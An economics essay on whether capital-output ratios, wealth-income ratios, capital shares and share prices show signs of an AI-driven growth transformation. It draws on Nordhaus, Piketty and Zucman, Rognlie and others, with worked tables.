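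The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate the values the indicator might have taken if it had stayed around its 2010 level and fluctuated as it had in the past. If the latest yearly average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, they call it strong evidence of a transformation. They call it mild evidence if the average is higher than 80% to 95% of the values, and contradictory evidence if it is higher than 20% or less.

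In the update of July 1, 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong ones were the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital. The mild ones included real interest rates, which had been neutral in an earlier version of the tracker, and the share of information processing equipment in all business equipment, which had recovered to its level of the early 2000s after the decline Nordhaus noticed. Growth in output and productivity was neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

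Because the method compares each indicator with its 2010 level, one that has been rising steadily for decades will eventually score as "strong" without speeding up. The researchers chose this deliberately because they regard a persistent trend as evidence, and they describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. These are also the quantities that were already rising in Nordhaus's data.

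Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, keeps the capital-output ratio as a test but reverses the expected direction of change. He finds that output per unit of capital, the inverse of the ratio, was flat or falling in 13 of 17 American sectors from 1998 to 2023. Output per worker rose by 1.9% a year, and nearly all of that growth came from more capital per worker.

Nachtrieb argues that capital must produce at least enough to cover wages, taxes on production and the replacement of worn-out machines, or it loses money. Companies make the most profitable investments first, so each new round of capital produces less per dollar than the capital already in place. As new capital moves closer to that minimum, average output per dollar gradually falls. AI could reverse this if it made new capital more productive per dollar each year. Nachtrieb calculates that if that productivity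 improved by 1% a year from 2027, growth would reach 2.4% by 2050 instead of 1.5%. Output per unit of capital would curve upwards, and the capital-output ratio would fall.

He argues that no such improvement has occurred since the war, even with computers and the internet. His estimates support this for six of the 14 sectors he models. For the other eight, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a large effect.

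Nachtrieb's finding seems to contradict Nordhaus's, since falling output per unit of capital means a rising capital-output ratio. One reason for the difference is that almost all of the fall in the ratio that Nordhaus measured took place before 2000, and Nachtrieb's data begin in 1998. Nachtrieb also leaves real estate out of his overall figures, while Nordhaus's capital stock includes housing.

The number of sectors where the capital-output ratio rose also doesn't show whether the overall ratio rose, because output can shift toward sectors with lower ratios. Suppose factories, with a ratio of 4, and services, with a ratio of 1, each produce half of output. The overall ratio is 2.5. If both ratios rise by 10% while services grow to 70% of output, the overall ratio falls to about 2.1.

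The BLS figures on capital services, which exclude owner-occupied homes, are consistent with Nachtrieb's account for most of his period. Output per unit of capital services fell by 0.6% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 0.2% a year from 2007 to 2019. Since then it has risen by 0.1% a year, the direction he expects from productive AI, but this rise is tiny and output per unit fell again in 2025. Nordhaus would read the same numbers as a sign that no singularity is coming.

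## What long-run data on wealth and income show

The wealth-income ratio has risen while Nordhaus's real capital-output ratio has fallen. Piketty and Zucman found that private wealth in eight large rich economies rose from 200–300% of a year's national income in 1970 to 400–600% in 2010. The cause matters because a rise that large could suggest that capital was taking over production.

For four of the countries, Piketty and Zucman used older estimates to extend the official balance sheets back to 1700 (Britain and France), 1770 (the United States) and 1870 (Germany). National wealth in Britain and France was worth 600–800% of annual income from 1700 to 1914, with no clear trend. It then fell from 719% in 1910 to 241% in 1950 in Britain, and from 747% to 261% in France. By 2010 private wealth in Europe was approaching the 600–700% of income it had been worth in the eighteenth and nineteenth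 centuries.

Wartime destruction accounts for only 4% of the collapse in Britain, where low saving accounts for 46% and falling asset prices for the other half. In France and Germany, destruction accounts for about a quarter. Piketty and Zucman attribute much of the fall in prices to policies that restricted owners of capital. Governments began to lift these restrictions in the 1980s.

The United States followed a flatter path. Its national wealth was 469% of income in 1910, 380% in 1950 and 431% in 2010. Private wealth rose from just over 300% of income in 1970 to almost 500% in 2007, then fell to about 400% by 2010 because of the financial crisis. This was the smallest rise of the eight countries. Faster population growth helps explain the lower American level, because under the formula β = s/g, faster growth means a lower ratio. The formula also helps explain why the ratio was so high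 in farming societies that grew by 1% a year or less.

### Saving and asset prices

Wealth grows when people save and when the assets they already own rise in price faster than consumer goods. Piketty and Zucman used national accounts data for saving and attributed the rest of the growth in wealth to price gains. From 1970 to 2010, American national wealth grew 3.0% a year after inflation. Saving contributed 2.1 percentage points and price gains 0.8. In Britain, saving contributed 1.5 points and price gains 2.0.

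By this method, saving explains 72% of the growth in American wealth, but it doesn't explain the rise in the ratio. American income grew 2.8% a year, so wealth had to grow that fast just to keep the ratio steady, and saving alone fell short. Dividing 40 years of price gains out of the 2010 figures shows how much they mattered:

| Country | National wealth, 1970 (% of income) | National wealth, 2010 | 2010 without price gains | Change in housing, 1970–2010 | Change in other domestic capital |
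|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 404 | 431 | about 310 | +41 | +17 |
| Britain | 314 | 523 | about 240 | +202 | −13 |
| France | 351 | 605 | about 420 | +267 | +11 |
| Germany | 313 | 416 | about 490 | +112 | −41 |

Without price gains, the ratio would have fallen in the United States and Britain. It would still have risen in France and Germany, which saved more of their income.

Price gains calculated this way also include any saving that statisticians missed. Most national accounts at the time didn't count research and development as investment. After adding generous estimates of this spending, Piketty and Zucman attribute about 40% of the average rise in the ratio to prices and 60% to saving.

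They regard the price gains as mostly a recovery from earlier losses. Relative to consumer prices, British assets lost 1.9% a year from 1910 to 1950, then gained 0.9% a year until 1980 and 2.4% a year until 2010. Over the whole century the gain was only 0.2% a year. The American figures fit this account less well. Price gains there averaged 0.8% a year from 1870 to 2010, enough to triple an asset's value.

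### Land and housing

Around 1700, farmland was worth four to five years of national income in Britain and France. Its value is now negligible by comparison, and housing, offices, machines and patents have replaced it.

In the early United States, farmland was worth only one to two years of income, partly because there was so much of it. Piketty and Zucman explain this with an elasticity of substitution between land and labour below one. A few million people could make only limited use of a continent, so having more land reduced its price proportionally more than it increased the quantity. The same could happen with machines, and a country could then have far more capital but a lower wealth-income ratio.

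Housing accounted for most of the rise in domestic capital after 1970, with shares of about 70% in the United States and more than 100% in Britain. Economists who divide corporate capital by corporate output get a ratio of 2 or 3, compared with the 5 or 6 that Piketty and Zucman report for most rich countries. Piketty and Zucman object to leaving housing out because it is about half of all capital and owners can convert buildings between homes and offices. That is a good reason to include housing in a study of wealth, but the narrower ratio is more useful for a test of automation because housing does not replace workers, even when its price rises.

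Even the narrower ratio can mislead when it relies on share prices. Investors have valued German companies at about half the cost of their assets since the 1970s. Piketty and Zucman suggest this is because workers' representatives share control of the companies with shareholders.

### Was capital replacing labour?

The capital share rose along with the ratio, from 15–25% of income in the 1970s to 25–35% in 2010. Piketty and Zucman suggest that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour may therefore be above one. With an elasticity of 1.5, a doubling of the ratio from 2.5 to 5 would raise the capital share from 28% to 36%, which is roughly what happened. If they are right, rich economies already meet the main condition for Nordhaus's singularity.

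Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objects that rising prices can produce the same pattern at any elasticity. If rents and house prices both double, the ratio and the capital share rise even if no machine has replaced a worker. He calculates that the average ratio rose by 223 percentage points from 1970 to 2010 but would have risen by only 35 without price gains, so prices account for 84% of the increase. When he values companies at the recorded value of their assets instead of their share price, he finds that the ratio would have fallen without price gains.

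In Rognlie's figures, housing accounts for about 80% of the rise in the capital-output ratio. It accounts for more than all of the rise in capital's share of income, because the share from housing grew by 3.4 percentage points while the share from other capital fell by 1.9 points.

Piketty and Zucman respond on prices mainly by adjusting for research, which reduces the contribution of prices to 40%. Rognlie replies that recorded asset values avoid the problem because they leave research out of both saving and wealth. But these values also leave out much of the value of patents and software, which matters in a study of AI. The size of the price effect is therefore uncertain, but both sides find that it is large.

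Rognlie also points out that Piketty and Zucman's elasticity refers to output after depreciation (net), whereas most published estimates refer to output before it (gross). Suppose a machine earns 10% of its cost a year and loses 5% to wear. If its earnings fall by a tenth, to 9%, the net return falls by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. Because net returns fall faster, a net elasticity of 1.5 requires a gross elasticity of about 2.3. Of the 31 published estimates that Rognlie cites, 30 are below 2, and the median is about 0.5.

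*What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from 44 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which have a median of 0.54. Piketty's argument requires a gross elasticity of 1.7 to 2.1. Raval also shows that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about technical progress. Using data on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010, he gets an elasticity of 1.9 if he assumes that technical progress favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.56 if he allows it to favour one of them at a steady rate. The lower estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.07.

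Rognlie acknowledges that the critics' evidence could underestimate the long-run elasticity, because firms may take decades to redesign production around cheaper capital and studies of shorter periods may miss this. Piketty and Zucman also think the elasticity has risen as technology has created more uses for capital, from well below one in the eighteenth century to above one today. However, Raval cites a study that was designed to capture long-run changes and found an elasticity of only 0.40 to 0.65.

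Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) uses the long-run record to argue against Piketty. If capital had been an easy substitute for labour for centuries, they say, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. They also think it would then be a strange coincidence for the capital share to have stayed roughly constant. This second argument is weaker, because by their own account the share has ranged from 20% to 40%. Nordhaus's model supports the argument from steady growth.

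Slower growth and dearer assets therefore explain most of the historical rise in the wealth-income ratio, with little sign that capital was replacing labour.

### The ratio since 2010

Wealth has kept growing faster than income. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of its 2026 report, puts world wealth at just over 400% of income in 1995 and more than 600% in 2025. Private wealth in North America and Oceania also exceeded 600% of income in 2025, despite a fall after the pandemic. The capital share of world income rose from 39% in 1980 to 47% in 2025.

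China's ratio reached about 900% by the early 2020s, the highest of any major economy, so a high ratio doesn't always mean slow growth. But combining a high ratio with fast growth requires very high saving, rising asset prices or both. If income grows 5% a year and asset prices rise only as fast as other prices, a country has to save 45% of its income to hold the ratio at 900%.

Share prices have driven the most recent increase in US household wealth. *Fed's Flow of Funds* (Calculated Risk, 2026) quotes Federal Reserve figures that put the net worth of households and nonprofits at $181.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, still below the 2021 peak relative to GDP. *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) reports that household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, to $195.9 trillion, and that shares accounted for $10.7 trillion of the gain.

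With GDP at roughly $32 trillion a year, household wealth rose from about 5.7 to 6.1 years of output in three months. Piketty and Zucman's definition would give a figure closer to seven. It leaves out cars and furniture, which lowers the ratio, but raises it by more by dividing by national income, which is smaller than GDP. By that measure, the American ratio is now near Europe's pre-1914 levels.

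In *AI wealth effect*, Peck and Phillips (2026) credit the AI boom with the gain in the value of households' shares. The Federal Reserve total doesn't separate AI companies from others, so it can't show how much of the gain is due to them. The total also changes direction quickly, and it fell by $7.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2022.

### Share prices as an early signal

Share prices could respond to AI years before output does, because they reflect expected profits, including those from machines nobody has built yet.

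But other things move share prices in the same way. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the return investors require minus the dividend growth they expect. A share that will pay $4 next year, with a required return of 7% and expected growth of 3%, is worth $100.

| What changes | Calculation | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 ÷ (7% − 3%) | $100 |
| Investors expect dividends to grow 4% a year | $4 ÷ (7% − 4%) | $133 |
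| Interest rates fall and investors accept 6% | $4 ÷ (6% − 3%) | $133 |
| A monopoly raises its prices and pays a third more | $5.33 ÷ (7% − 3%) | $133 |
| Expected growth and the required return both rise by one point | $4 ÷ (8% − 4%) | $100 |

The price rises by a third in three of these cases, but investors expect faster growth in only one of them. A similar calculation applies to land, whose price rises when buyers expect higher rents or when interest rates fall.

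In the last case, investors expect faster growth but the price doesn't move. This could easily happen before a singularity, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and interest rates rise when they save less. Trammell and Patel accept that share prices might even fall while dividends rise.

Interest rates can help distinguish these explanations. Peck and Phillips report that the yield on ten-year American government bonds jumped above 5.3% at the start of October 2026, a level rarely seen since 2002. Falling rates are therefore unlikely to explain the boom in shares. The combination of high share prices and high rates could reflect expectations of faster growth, but it could also reflect a bubble at a time of heavy government borrowing or inflation.

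Past peaks in the ratio are a reason for caution in using it to predict growth. Private wealth in Japan reached almost 700% of national income in 1990, at the height of a bubble in shares and property. Income per person grew 3.6% a year over the two decades before the peak, but only 0.5% a year over the two decades after it. Piketty and Zucman suggest using the wealth-income ratio to spot bubbles, and it has a better record of doing that than of predicting growth.

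The ratio may also be least accurate for the companies that matter most. Many AI start-ups are private, and Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Statisticians typically value private firms by comparing them with similar listed companies, which is hard to do for a start-up with a new technology.

### If machines could do all the work

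Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Until now, extra capital has become less useful when there were too few people to work with it, as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. This has held down the return on capital and raised wages. Robots that can do every job need no workers, so they would stay useful however many were built. Capital could then build more capital without labour holding it back, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

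Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but thinks it might level off at 70% or 80%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must outgrow labour forever. Capital can keep growing that way only if each new machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting, no matter how many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder by making existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% of its cost every year.

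This is a serious obstacle if machines eventually stop improving. If they keep improving, a dollar buys a more capable machine each year, and with an elasticity above one, the machine's earnings per dollar also keep rising. Steady progress sets the hurdle at a constant 33%, so earnings would eventually exceed it. Albrecht's argument is then stronger where he mentions other limits, such as land, that could make additional machines less valuable.

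Neither outcome requires a high current-cost capital-output ratio. The capital share equals that ratio times the return. If capital earned 33% a year before depreciation and received all income, it would be worth three years of output, slightly less than American fixed assets are worth today. If the share levelled off at 70% with the same return, the ratio would be about 2.1. With longer-lived machines that needed to earn 8%, a 70% share would mean a ratio of almost 9.
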